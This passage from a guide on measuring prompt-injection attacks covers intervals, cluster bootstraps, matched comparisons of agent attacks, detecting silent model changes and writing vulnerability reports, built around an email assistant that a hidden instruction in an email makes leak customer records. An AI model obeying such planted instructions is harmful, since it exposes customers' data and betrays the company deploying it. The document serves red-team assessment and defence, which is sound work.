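The Wilson interval is a good default for independent attempts with one wording. Its coverage averages close to 95% but is lower at some true rates. For example, if the true rate is 0.4%, the Wilson interval from 40 attempts contains it only 85% of the time, because even a single leak puts the lower limit at 0.44%. Clopper-Pearson is better when the stated confidence must hold whatever the true rate is, such as when a contract sets a maximum leak rate.

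The Bayesian method suits an assessor who wants to state the probability that the true rate lies in a given range, which a confidence interval doesn't allow. With the uniform prior, there is an 89% probability that the email assistant's true leak rate is above 10%. That result depends on the prior, though, and a uniform prior implies that attacks work half the time on average, which is a strange starting point for a well-defended product. The middle 95% of the posterior also always excludes zero, so after a test with no leaks it makes more sense to report only an upper limit. For 0 leaks in 40 attempts, the 95% upper limit is 7.0%.

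### The dispute over normal approximations

Two papers on evaluating language models give conflicting advice about the normal interval. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends it as the standard way to report uncertainty. Miller treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. This justifies using the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of large samples follow an approximately normal curve.

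Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised tests have too few questions for normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using 100 true success rates and 200 data sets for each combination of rate and test size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide in practice.

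The disagreement is mostly about small samples. Miller assumes a large number of questions and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work for tests with thousands of questions. They don't name a safe minimum because they think it depends too much on the circumstances, but they point out that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Both papers advise against using the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual results, for a simple success rate. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it performed poorly in small samples.

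The normal interval is less reliable for attack success rates than the 92.5% suggests. The simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whereas attacks on well-defended systems have rates near zero, where the approximation is worst. If the true rate is 1%, a normal interval from 100 attempts contains it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of tests produce no successes and therefore an interval of zero width. The same thing happens with 1,000 attempts at a true rate of 0.1%, so a large number of attempts isn't enough to make the normal interval safe. This is why the earlier rule of thumb requires at least ten expected successes, though an assessor who always uses the Wilson interval doesn't need that rule.

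### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals account only for chance variation in a limited number of attempts and assume that the judge is always right. If a person reviewed the email assistant's six reported leaks and found that two were false, the count would fall to 4 in 40 and the Wilson interval would become 4% to 23%. When nobody has checked every verdict, the correction for judge error described earlier accounts for the judge's error rates in the interval.

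A confidence interval applies only to what the assessor sampled. If the assessor tested many wordings but one person wrote them all in the same style, the interval for their average success rate could be narrow but far from the rate that real attackers would achieve. If the provider replaces the model after the test, the interval applies only to the old model. No formula can widen an interval by the right amount for these problems, so the report has to describe them in words.

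### Resampling whole wordings

The methods above treat all attempts as independent, so their intervals for a family's average are too narrow when several attempts share a wording. The cluster bootstrap allows for this clustering by imitating what would happen if the assessor had drawn a different set of wordings:

1. From the wordings tested, draw the same number of wordings at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
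2. For each wording drawn, include all of its attempts.
3. Calculate the success rate of this new data set.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and sort the resulting rates.
5. Report the 250th and the 9,750th rates as the limits of the 95% interval.

Suppose the assessor tries 20 wordings ten times each. Six wordings cause a leak in five of their ten attempts, and the other 14 never do, for a total of 30 leaks in 200 attempts. The Wilson interval for 30 in 200 is 10.7% to 20.6%. In the bootstrap, a typical draw contains six working wordings, but some draws contain only two and others ten. Each working wording adds 2.5 points to the success rate, so the 95% interval runs from 5% to 25%, about twice as wide as the Wilson interval.

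Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which gives the same answer here without resampling. At the average rate of 15%, each wording should produce 1.5 leaks in ten attempts. The six wordings that work each exceed this by 3.5, and the other 14 fall short by 1.5. The squared differences add up to 6 × 3.5² + 14 × 1.5², or 105. The standard error is √105 / 200, or 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 if the attempts were independent. The 95% interval is again 5% to 25%.

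The size of the correction varies widely between tests. Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

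A confidence interval can be wide despite a large number of runs if the runs are not independent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 successful attack runs from an agent-safety data set. In 84.9% of them, the attack reached the agent through a service's response rather than a local file or similar source. Their interval for this share is 80.1% to 89.4%, whereas 9,199 independent runs would have given a margin of only 0.7 percentage points. The runs came from 266 pairs of tasks, and every run of a pair had the same delivery route, so repeating a pair added no information about this share. A sample of 266 independent observations would have a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, close to the reported margin.

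If the wordings themselves come from a few templates, the assessor should resample whole templates, along with all their wordings and attempts.

### Few clusters and hierarchical models

The cluster bootstrap can only reuse the wordings in the test, so it works badly when there are few of them. Suppose one wording in ten always works and the others never do. An assessor who tries five wordings 40 times each has a 59% chance of choosing five that don't work. Every resample then has a success rate of 0%, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0% and fails in the same way as the normal interval. Even in the favourable case where the wordings' success rates follow a normal curve, an interval from five wordings contains the family's average only about 85% of the time, and one from ten about 90%.

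Statisticians have developed corrections for small numbers of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites two of the main papers, by Bell and McCaffrey (2002) on clustered standard errors and by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) on improved bootstraps. But no correction can supply information about wordings the test didn't include, so adding wordings is always the better remedy.

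A hierarchical model estimates both the average success rate across wordings and the spread between them. It assumes that each wording has its own rate, drawn from a common distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use a beta distribution with two unknowns, the average and a number d that controls the spread. When d is large, all wordings have nearly the same rate, and when it is close to zero, each wording works either almost always or almost never. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is 1/(1 + d). The method tries many combinations of the average and d and weights each by how well it predicts the observed counts. The 95% interval is the range of averages that contains the middle 95% of the total weight.

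For five wordings with no leaks in 200 attempts, this model still gives an upper limit above zero. The 95% upper limit on the family's average would be 1.5% if wording made no difference, and 39% if each wording either always or never worked. The model's limit lies between the two because the data don't establish which case applies. It is imprecise because five wordings provide little information about the rest of the family.

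In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered data, only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size, while the ordinary and clustered normal intervals were too narrow in small samples. This comparison favours the hierarchical model because the simulated data came from the same model that the method assumes. The simulations also covered cases where the true rates didn't match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. With few clusters, the prior for d matters, so an assessor should repeat the calculation with another reasonable prior and report both intervals if they differ noticeably.

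A hierarchical model also gives better estimates for individual wordings. If a family has an average success rate of 15% and a ρ of 0.3, a wording that worked in three of its four attempts gets an estimate of 53% instead of 75%. With a ρ of 0.1, the estimate would be 33%, because success rates vary less between wordings in that family. This reduces the bias towards lucky wordings described earlier, although fresh attempts are still a better check.

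### NIST's guidance on statistical models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance on this kind of modelling from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that explicit statistical models make benchmark results more accurate and reliable. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across a wider population of similar questions). NIST explains that the two need different methods for estimating uncertainty and advises evaluators to state which one they mean.

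The guidance is about accuracy, but the distinction also applies to the example with 20 wordings. If the 15% describes only those 20 wordings, the uncertainty comes only from the limited number of attempts with each, and the interval is roughly 11% to 19%. If it describes the whole family, the interval is 5% to 25%. The naive interval of 11% to 21% is wrong in both cases.

NIST compares simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a common type of hierarchical model. For the email assistant, such a model would express the log-odds of a leak, ln(p / (1 - p)), as an overall level plus an adjustment for each wording. The model assumes these adjustments follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread. It can also include fixed adjustments, such as for the email's position in the inbox. Keller and colleagues add that these models show how much of the variation comes from each source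 and how difficult each test item is. An assessor could use this to see whether wording or position matters more.

NIST's case for these models assumes that they are well specified, meaning that their assumptions fit the data. Attack results may well violate those assumptions. For example, if most wordings never work and a few always do, a normal curve describes the wordings' adjustments poorly. Before relying on the interval, the assessor should simulate data from the fitted model and check that the simulated data contain about as many wordings with no leaks as the real test did.

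### Comparing separate sets of attempts

Suppose the company adds a filter to the email assistant. The assessor runs the same wording 40 times on each version, and the old version leaks six times and the new one never. The simplest interval for the difference combines the two standard errors:

(p1 - p2) ± 1.96 × √(p1(1 - p1)/n1 + p2(1 - p2)/n2)

This gives 3.9 to 26.1 points, the same limits as the normal interval for the old version alone, because the formula treats the new version's rate as exactly zero. A method that Robert Newcombe published in 1998 avoids this by using the Wilson limits of each rate, here written l for lower and u for upper:

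lower limit = (p1 - p2) - √((p1 - l1)² + (u2 - p2)²)

upper limit = (p1 - p2) + √((u1 - p1)² + (p2 - l2)²)

The Wilson limits are 7.1% and 29.1% for the old version and 0% and 8.8% for the new one. Newcombe's method combines them into an interval of 3 to 29 points for the difference. The filter very probably helps, but it could have cut the leak rate by only a few points or by almost 30. Bowyer and colleagues consider Newcombe's method better than the normal approximation. They also call it harder to implement, but it can be done in a spreadsheet.

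Fisher's exact test addresses the narrower question of whether chance alone could explain the difference. If the filter had no effect, each of the six leaks in the 80 attempts would be equally likely to fall in either group of 40. The chance that all six would fall in the old version's group is 1.3%, and the chance that all six would fall in the new version's group is the same. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this uneven if there were no real difference, is therefore 2.6%. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

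Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, as Clopper-Pearson is for a single rate, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison for small tests. The assessor draws many pairs of rates from the two versions' beta distributions and uses the share of pairs in which the new version has the lower rate to estimate the probability that it is better. With uniform priors, that probability is 99.4% here. This includes even tiny improvements, so the probability that the filter makes a worthwhile difference is lower.

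A reader can roughly compare two published rates if each comes with a standard error. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This works even if the tests used different random samples of questions from the same population, but not if the rates measure different things.

### Comparing matched cases

When two attacks run on the same cases, or two targets face the same attacks, some cases are easy for both and others hard for both. Comparing the results case by case removes this shared variation, which usually makes the difference more precise. Miller's formula subtracts twice the covariance of the two scores from the variance of the difference. If both scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance in half. (Miller's own example gives a reduction of one third, which doesn't follow from the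 formula.)

McNemar's test applies this idea to successes and failures. For example, in a study of computer-operating agents by Xiong and colleagues, their SIR attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 12 of 50 cases (24%), and an existing attack called StepJack succeeded in 6 of the same 50 (12%). Each case counts as one success or failure, with up to ten attempts allowed.

| | StepJack succeeded | StepJack failed |
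|---|---|---|
| SIR succeeded | 6 cases | 6 cases |
| SIR failed | 0 cases | 38 cases |

If an assessor ignored the matching and used Fisher's test, the p-value would be 19%, and the interval for the difference would run from -3 to 27 points. McNemar's test uses only the six cases in which one attack succeeded and the other failed. If the attacks were equally good, each of these cases would have a 50% chance of favouring SIR. All six did, which gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5^6, or 3.1%.

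McNemar's test is the right one for these data, and its result is just significant, but it depends on only six cases, in which SIR succeeded and StepJack failed. If SIR had failed in one of them, the p-value would have been 6.3%. If SIR had won all six but StepJack had won one other case that SIR lost, it would have been 12.5%. The normal interval for the difference between matched cases runs from about 3 to 21 percentage points, and Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow in small samples. SIR is probably better than StepJack on this model, but more cases are needed to support the claim that it doubles the success rate.

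The cases also weren't fully independent. SIR keeps a library of lessons from failures and uses it on later cases, so one lucky discovery could have produced several of the six wins. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence as a limitation.

An assessor who makes repeated attempts can test the old and new versions of the email assistant with the same wordings, and should match the results by wording. Matching them by attempt number would not help, because the seventh attempt on the old version has no special connection with the seventh on the new one. The assessor should calculate the change in success rate for each wording and then bootstrap these changes, resampling whole wordings as before.

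### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Two rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean there is no real difference. Suppose an attack succeeds in 34 of 100 attempts on one target and 20 of 100 on another. The Wilson intervals are 25% to 44% and 13% to 29%, which overlap, but the interval for the difference is 2 to 26 percentage points, which excludes zero.

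Requiring that the two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. If two rates have the same standard error, their normal 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough for significance at the 5% level. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference between independent tests, but if they do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant.

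Overlap between separate intervals is even less informative when cases are matched, because the intervals ignore the matching. On Claude Opus 4.8, SIR's interval is 14.3% to 37.4% and StepJack's is 5.6% to 23.8%. These overlap by almost ten percentage points, but the difference is significant in the matched test. Xiong and colleagues report both intervals but base their conclusion on the matched test.

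### Testing many attack categories

A 5% significance threshold means that about one comparison in 20 will look significant when nothing has changed. If the assessor compares the old and new versions of the email assistant on 20 independent categories of attack, and the update changed none of the success rates, there is a 64% chance of at least one false finding. A report that then announces a new weakness to calendar invitations, without mentioning the other 19 categories, could be describing a chance result. The same problem affects 95% confidence intervals, since on average one in 20 will miss its true rate.

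The simplest way to correct for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and a 5% threshold, a difference needs a p-value below 0.25% to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but the assessor needs nearly twice as many attempts per category to keep the same power.

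Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that fails. Xiong and colleagues applied it to nine comparisons, SIR against three other attacks on each of three models, and all nine remained significant. Under Bonferroni, the comparison with StepJack on Claude Opus 4.8 would have failed, because its p-value of 3.1% is above the threshold of 0.56% (5% divided by nine).

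It came close to failing under Holm's method too. The seventh-smallest p-value, for SIR against StepJack on Gemini 3.5 Flash, was 1.56%, just below the required 1.67%. The two attacks had different results in seven cases, and SIR succeeded in all of them. If there had been only six such cases, the method would have stopped at that step, and three of the nine comparisons would have lost significance, including the one on Claude Opus 4.8.

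The number of comparisons has to include those the assessor ran but didn't report. It is better to name one or two main comparisons before the test and treat the others as exploratory. If an exploratory category shows a suspicious change, the assessor can run fresh attempts on both versions for that category alone and test only the new results, at the ordinary 5% threshold.

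## Recording the model version and detecting changes to the model

A month after the email assistant leaked data in 6 of 40 attempts, the assessor sends the same email in 20 fresh sessions and sees no leak. The assistant may have changed, even though the product has the same name and the company has not announced an update. Or the leak rate may be the same, and the 20 attempts produced no leak by chance. How much the assessor can conclude depends largely on what the log of the first test contains.

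### What can change under the same name

The company writes the target's system prompt, chooses its tools and may run its own filters. The model provider controls the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its own safety filters, the serving software and the router, which sends each request to a particular server or model. A change to any of these can alter an attack's success probability even if the product's name stays the same.

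*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists other changes from autumn 2026. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended rerunning evaluations that involve images. An assessor who attacked a screen-reading agent built on either model on 24 September and again on 26 September would have tested two different targets. On 30 October, OpenAI began letting developers replace the tool list of a running agent session, so tools can now change even within an attempt. The same update changed the default method for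 shortening long session histories, which affects anyone who had kept the default.

Filters can also run outside the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs checks while an agent works, and these can stop a conversation for review. If a check stops an attack, the attempt fails even if the model would have obeyed the attacker. A stricter check would therefore lower the attack success rate without any change to the model.

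### A serving fault at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that altered Claude's outputs in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when the router started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

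The second fault made some servers occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug in the step that selects the most probable tokens. It sometimes left out the most probable token, depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic had already found in December 2024 that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token during greedy decoding (temperature 0).

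Anthropic's account covers the quality of answers and gives no figures for refusals or prompt injections, but such a fault could move a success rate in either direction. Suppose 16% of attempts on the email assistant reach a faulty server and the other attempts cause a leak 15% of the time. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 12.6%, if attempts that reach the faulty server never cause a leak, to 28.6%, if they always do.

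Misrouted requests also came in clusters, because follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server as the first. Several steps of one agent run could therefore be affected while another user saw nothing unusual on the same day. Exposure also depended on the platform. At its peak, misrouting affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, so the log should record the platform that served the model as well as the model's name.

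Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, more than a month after the first fault began, Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had identified the causes. An assessor who tested in August could only have learned of the problem later, by comparing the times of the attempts with the published dates.

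### Moving names and snapshots

A provider can point a moving name, or alias, at a newer model, while a snapshot name always refers to one version. OpenAI changed the model behind its moving name `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An assessor who tested `chat-latest` in September and retested it after the 7 October update was testing a different model. Google has similar names ending in "latest", which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. It also offers stable names and says the models behind them usually don't change.

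A model name's format doesn't show whether the name refers to a fixed snapshot or can be redirected to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the most recent dated snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with that generation. The assessor therefore has to look up each name in the provider's documentation and should save a copy of the page.

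A model snapshot fixes only part of the system being tested. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change. If a previously stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

Snapshots are also temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* each give a minimum notice period before a model becomes unavailable, and Google gives one for preview models.

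| Provider and type of model | Usual minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview | can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |
| Google, preview | 2 weeks |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Its GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. A company whose assistant runs on that model has two months to compare it with a replacement, because it can't keep its own copy of a hosted model. OpenAI's list of models includes any scheduled shutdown date, which the assessor can save with the results.

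Requests to a retired model normally fail, which makes the change obvious. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, for example, describes a 404 error. Companies that host other developers' models sometimes redirect requests instead. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Together AI's public changelog. In January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, so a script using the old name would have kept working.

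### What to record when the version is hidden

A response from a model interface usually includes a model name and a request ID. The assessor should save both with every attempt, along with the name requested, because the returned name sometimes shows which snapshot answered. It may instead repeat a moving name, which the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *More detailed information about models*, points out that OpenAI's list of models doesn't show which snapshot a moving name refers to. Requesting a specific snapshot by name avoids this problem.

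The request ID lets the provider find the request, though it doesn't identify the model version. Anthropic now includes the ID in error messages too, according to its *Release Notes*, and OpenAI recommends logging it for use with its support team. The provider may still refuse to explain a suspected change. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked about such changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details.

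Many products reveal neither a model name nor a request ID. The assessor can still record:

- the time of each attempt, with the time zone
- the app or browser version, the account type and the region
- every visible setting and the list of enabled tools
- the complete output, with screenshots of anything that can't be exported
- the vendor's release notes and status page on each day of testing

It is better to ask the vendor in writing for the model's name than to ask the assistant, because the assistant's answer is generated text and may be wrong. The same request can cover the dates of the last changes to the system prompt, tools and filters. For the email assistant, the company can supply the prompt, tool and filter files directly. Saving a hash of each file (a short code calculated from its contents) with every attempt makes even a one-word edit easy to spot.

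### Running the test so that a change becomes visible

Logging detects only changes that someone discloses or that affect a recorded field. Alternating between the versions being compared, recommended earlier because of server load, also protects against the changes that logging misses. Suppose the assessor instead tests the assistant without a new filter on Monday and with it on Tuesday, and overnight the provider makes a change that cuts the leak rate from 15% to 5%. Even if the filter does nothing, it will appear to have prevented two thirds of the leaks. If the assessor alternates between versions on both days, each will average 10%. Randomising which version goes first in each pair also prevents the alternation from matching a regular pattern in the service.

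Alternation protects the comparison but doesn't show whether anything changed. To detect changes, the assessor needs control prompts, a fixed set of inputs to run at the start and end of the test and again before any retest. Some should be harmless questions with short answers, and others should be requests the assistant sometimes refuses or old attacks with known success rates. Harmless questions alone would miss some changes, such as a new filter for suspicious emails, because their answers would stay the same.

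The most useful control attacks succeed about half the time. Suppose a change cuts the odds of success by 70%, which turns a 15% rate into 5% and a 50% rate into 23%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the fall from 15% takes about 140 attempts before the change and 140 after, while detecting the fall from 50% takes about 46 before and 46 after. An assessor with many control prompts should combine them into one planned comparison, because testing each separately would cause false alarms.

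The assessor could spread the 40 attempts of the main test over five days, making eight a day at different times. A real change to the model is then slightly more likely to happen during the test, but the dated log and the daily controls would help show when it happened. If the success rate shifts partway through, the assessor should report the two periods separately as well as the total.

### Detecting a change from the outputs

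Success counts use only one bit of information from each attempt. Statistical tests that compare the outputs themselves can detect a change with fewer requests. Most of these tests calculate a distance between a reference sample and a sample collected later. To judge whether the distance is large, a permutation test pools all the outputs, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. The p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

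*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures the distance between two samples of answers by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, today's answers should resemble last month's as much as they resemble each other. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt in each sample, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at reduced precision or carried a hidden watermark, at a 5% false-alarm rate. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected the swap in every trial for nearly all pairs of different models, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

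They then compared 31 commercial services with Meta's published Llama weights. The test flagged 11 of them in summer 2024, when false alarms alone would have produced one or two. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An assessor can use the test on a closed model by replacing the published weights with an earlier sample from the same service. *You've Changed* (2025) also compares text generated from a fixed set of prompts at different times, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

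*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' test to smaller models running at reduced precision and found that its power was below 20%, often close to the 5% expected from chance. It also found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, even with a reputable provider. A test's reported power on one model therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for another, and a significant result doesn't necessarily mean that the weights changed.

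Tests that use token probabilities need far fewer requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" ten times per sample and compared the average log probabilities of the possible first tokens. On sets of slightly altered models, their method had an AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't give the rates of false alarms and missed changes, which depend on the chosen threshold. The method could detect one additional training step, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

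Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed this requirement with "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. Their method takes 50 reference samples for each of five prompts, then three samples per prompt to check for a change, and it reached an AUC of 0.90. One prompt isn't enough because, if each token appears half the time, three samples from an unchanged model have a 25% chance of all being the same token. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only 0.1%.

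| Test | What it needs | Requests | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching | Sampled text | About 250 in each sample | Median power 77.4%, 5% false alarms |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | 10 in each sample | AUC 0.915 |
| Border inputs | Temperature at or near 0 | 250 once, then 15 per check | AUC 0.90 |

The two cheaper tests don't work on some of the leading models. OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature or see log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default on Claude 4.7 and later models. For these models, the assessor has to compare new sampled text with a few hundred answers saved at the time of the first test, because those answers can't be collected after the model has changed.

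A change that affects only some requests is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates that detecting another model on 10% of requests takes about five times as many queries as detecting it on 50%, if that model gives telltale answers that the expected model hardly ever gives. If it gives the telltale answers only slightly more often than the expected model does, detection takes about 25 times as many.

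*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for this case. It runs the claimed model locally, adjusts for the service's apparent temperature and counts the answers that remain very improbable under that model. With 200 requests, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When 10% of answers came from another model, its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. TokenRhythm also adapted Gao and colleagues' test and set it to tolerate ordinary differences between honest services. That version detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on. API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't audit a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.

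### How often services change

Both teams led by Chauvin also monitored real services. Using log probabilities, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 services, or 0.86 per service per year. Using border inputs, they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days, or about 2.4 per service per year. At those rates, a service has a 7% to 18% chance of changing at least once in a given month.

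These figures are a rough guide at best. The providers confirmed almost none of the changes, the two methods have different thresholds, and neither can distinguish new weights from new serving software. Most of the monitored services ran open-weight models on other companies' servers. The log-probability method found no change on OpenAI's 19 services in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per service per year. The monitoring also doesn't show how many of the changes would have affected an attack.

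### Interpreting 0 leaks in 20 after 6 in 40

If the email assistant's leak rate were exactly 15% and hadn't changed, the chance of no leak in 20 attempts would be 0.85^20, or 3.9%. That figure overstates the evidence of a change because it treats the 15% as known. The Wilson interval for the first test begins at 7.1%, and at that rate the chance of no leak in 20 attempts would be 23%.

Fisher's test accounts for the uncertainty in both results. Here it gives a chance of C(40, 6) / C(60, 6), or 7.7%, that all six leaks would occur in the first 40 of the 60 attempts if nothing had changed. This one-sided p-value is appropriate only if the assessor was looking for a drop before seeing the results, for example because the company had announced a fix. Otherwise the two-sided p-value of 17% applies. Newcombe's interval for the drop in the leak rate runs from -3 to 29 percentage points, which includes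 zero.

Five more attempts without a leak would lower the one-sided p-value to 4.6%. But adding attempts because a result is almost significant is a form of repeated checking, so the assessor should plan a new test instead.

The assessor's knowledge of updates matters as much as the p-value. With a uniform prior on the leak rate, the first test implies a 5.2% chance of no leaks in the next 20 attempts if nothing has changed, compared with 100% if the attack is now completely blocked. Seeing no leaks in the retest therefore multiplies the odds of a complete block by about 19. If the assessor had no reason to expect a block and gave it a 5% chance beforehand, its probability rises to only about 51%. If the company had installed a filter that seemed equally likely to work or not, the probability rises from 50% to 95%.

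The best follow-up is to run the old and new versions side by side while the old snapshot is still available. If the old version still leaks and the new one doesn't, the model change is the likely cause. If neither leaks, a filter or another part of the system that both versions share may be responsible, or the first test may have overstated the rate. With 60 attempts on each version, the assessor would have about a 90% chance of finding a significant difference if the true rate is 15% for the old version and zero for the new one. Detecting a fall to only 5% would take about 140 attempts on each, as calculated earlier.

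Until then, the assessor can report that the email caused no leak in 20 attempts. This suggests the rate may have fallen, but it is also compatible with no change. The 95% upper limit for the new rate is 13.9%, which is too high to call the weakness fixed. If the log shows a different snapshot or system prompt, or the control prompts gave clearly different results, the assessor can add that the target changed between the tests, but not that this change stopped the leaks.

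## Writing a report on a vulnerability that triggers intermittently

An engineer who receives a report about the email assistant will probably try the malicious email once, see an ordinary summary and doubt the report. If the attack works on 15% of attempts, a single try produces an ordinary summary 85% of the time. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a late 2024 post on the company's program for paying outside researchers who report flaws, describes this problem. When an attack doesn't work, the staff who check reports can't tell whether they have set it up wrongly, whether the report is mistaken, or whether the attack works only once in a hundred tries and they should keep going. The report has to help them tell these cases apart.

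### The parts of the report

The report opens with a claim about what happens, in which product and how often. The success criterion comes next, because the recipient can't interpret the count without it.

The assessor then supplies the exact inputs as files. Copying the malicious email into a document can remove hidden characters, formatting or headers that the attack needs, so the recipient should get the raw file. The assessor also includes the employee's request, the saved starting state of the mailbox and memory, the settings and the model's snapshot.

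The report gives the number of attempts, the number of successes and a confidence interval, and lists every run the assessor excluded, with the reason. Suppose the mail server timed out in three of 43 runs before the assistant opened the email, and the other 40 runs produced six leaks. The leak rate over all 43 runs would be 14% if none of the three had produced a leak and 21% if all three had. Giving both figures shows the recipient that the exclusions matter little.

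A description of the judge should come with evidence that it works. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited a benchmark of 102 scripts that claim to reproduce known flaws in conventional software. Chen tested 30 cases that signalled success on the vulnerable software against a repaired version, and 20 still signalled success. Of 19 cases tested with harmless input, 7 also signalled success. One script was supposed to crash OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, through a known flaw, but it crashed the repaired version too because it passed the library an empty value that can crash any version. Chen calls the results exploratory, and they come from a single benchmark, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

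For the email assistant, the equivalent check is a control run with the same email without the hidden instruction. If the judge still reports leaks, either the judge is wrong or something other than the instruction is causing them.

The logs should include failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that a recipient who sees no leak can compare their run with the logged failures. If the assistant opened the email in all of the assessor's failed attempts but never opens it in the recipient's, the recipient's set-up is probably wrong.

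The last part is a replay script that restores the starting state, runs the attack, applies the success criterion and saves the output. The assessor should try it on a clean machine before sending it. Chen also tested 18 sets of published research software on a clean system, and only 10 completed their own workflow. One more did after Chen installed missing components. Common causes of failure included missing lists of required software and reliance on outside services or data.

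### A specimen report

This specimen applies the same order to the email assistant, with invented names and dates.

> **Title:** A hidden instruction in an email can make the email assistant send customer data to an outside address
>
> **Claim:** An outsider can cause the leak with a single email. The employee only has to ask the assistant to summarise new mail. The assistant leaked a customer record in 6 of 40 attempts with one wording.
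>
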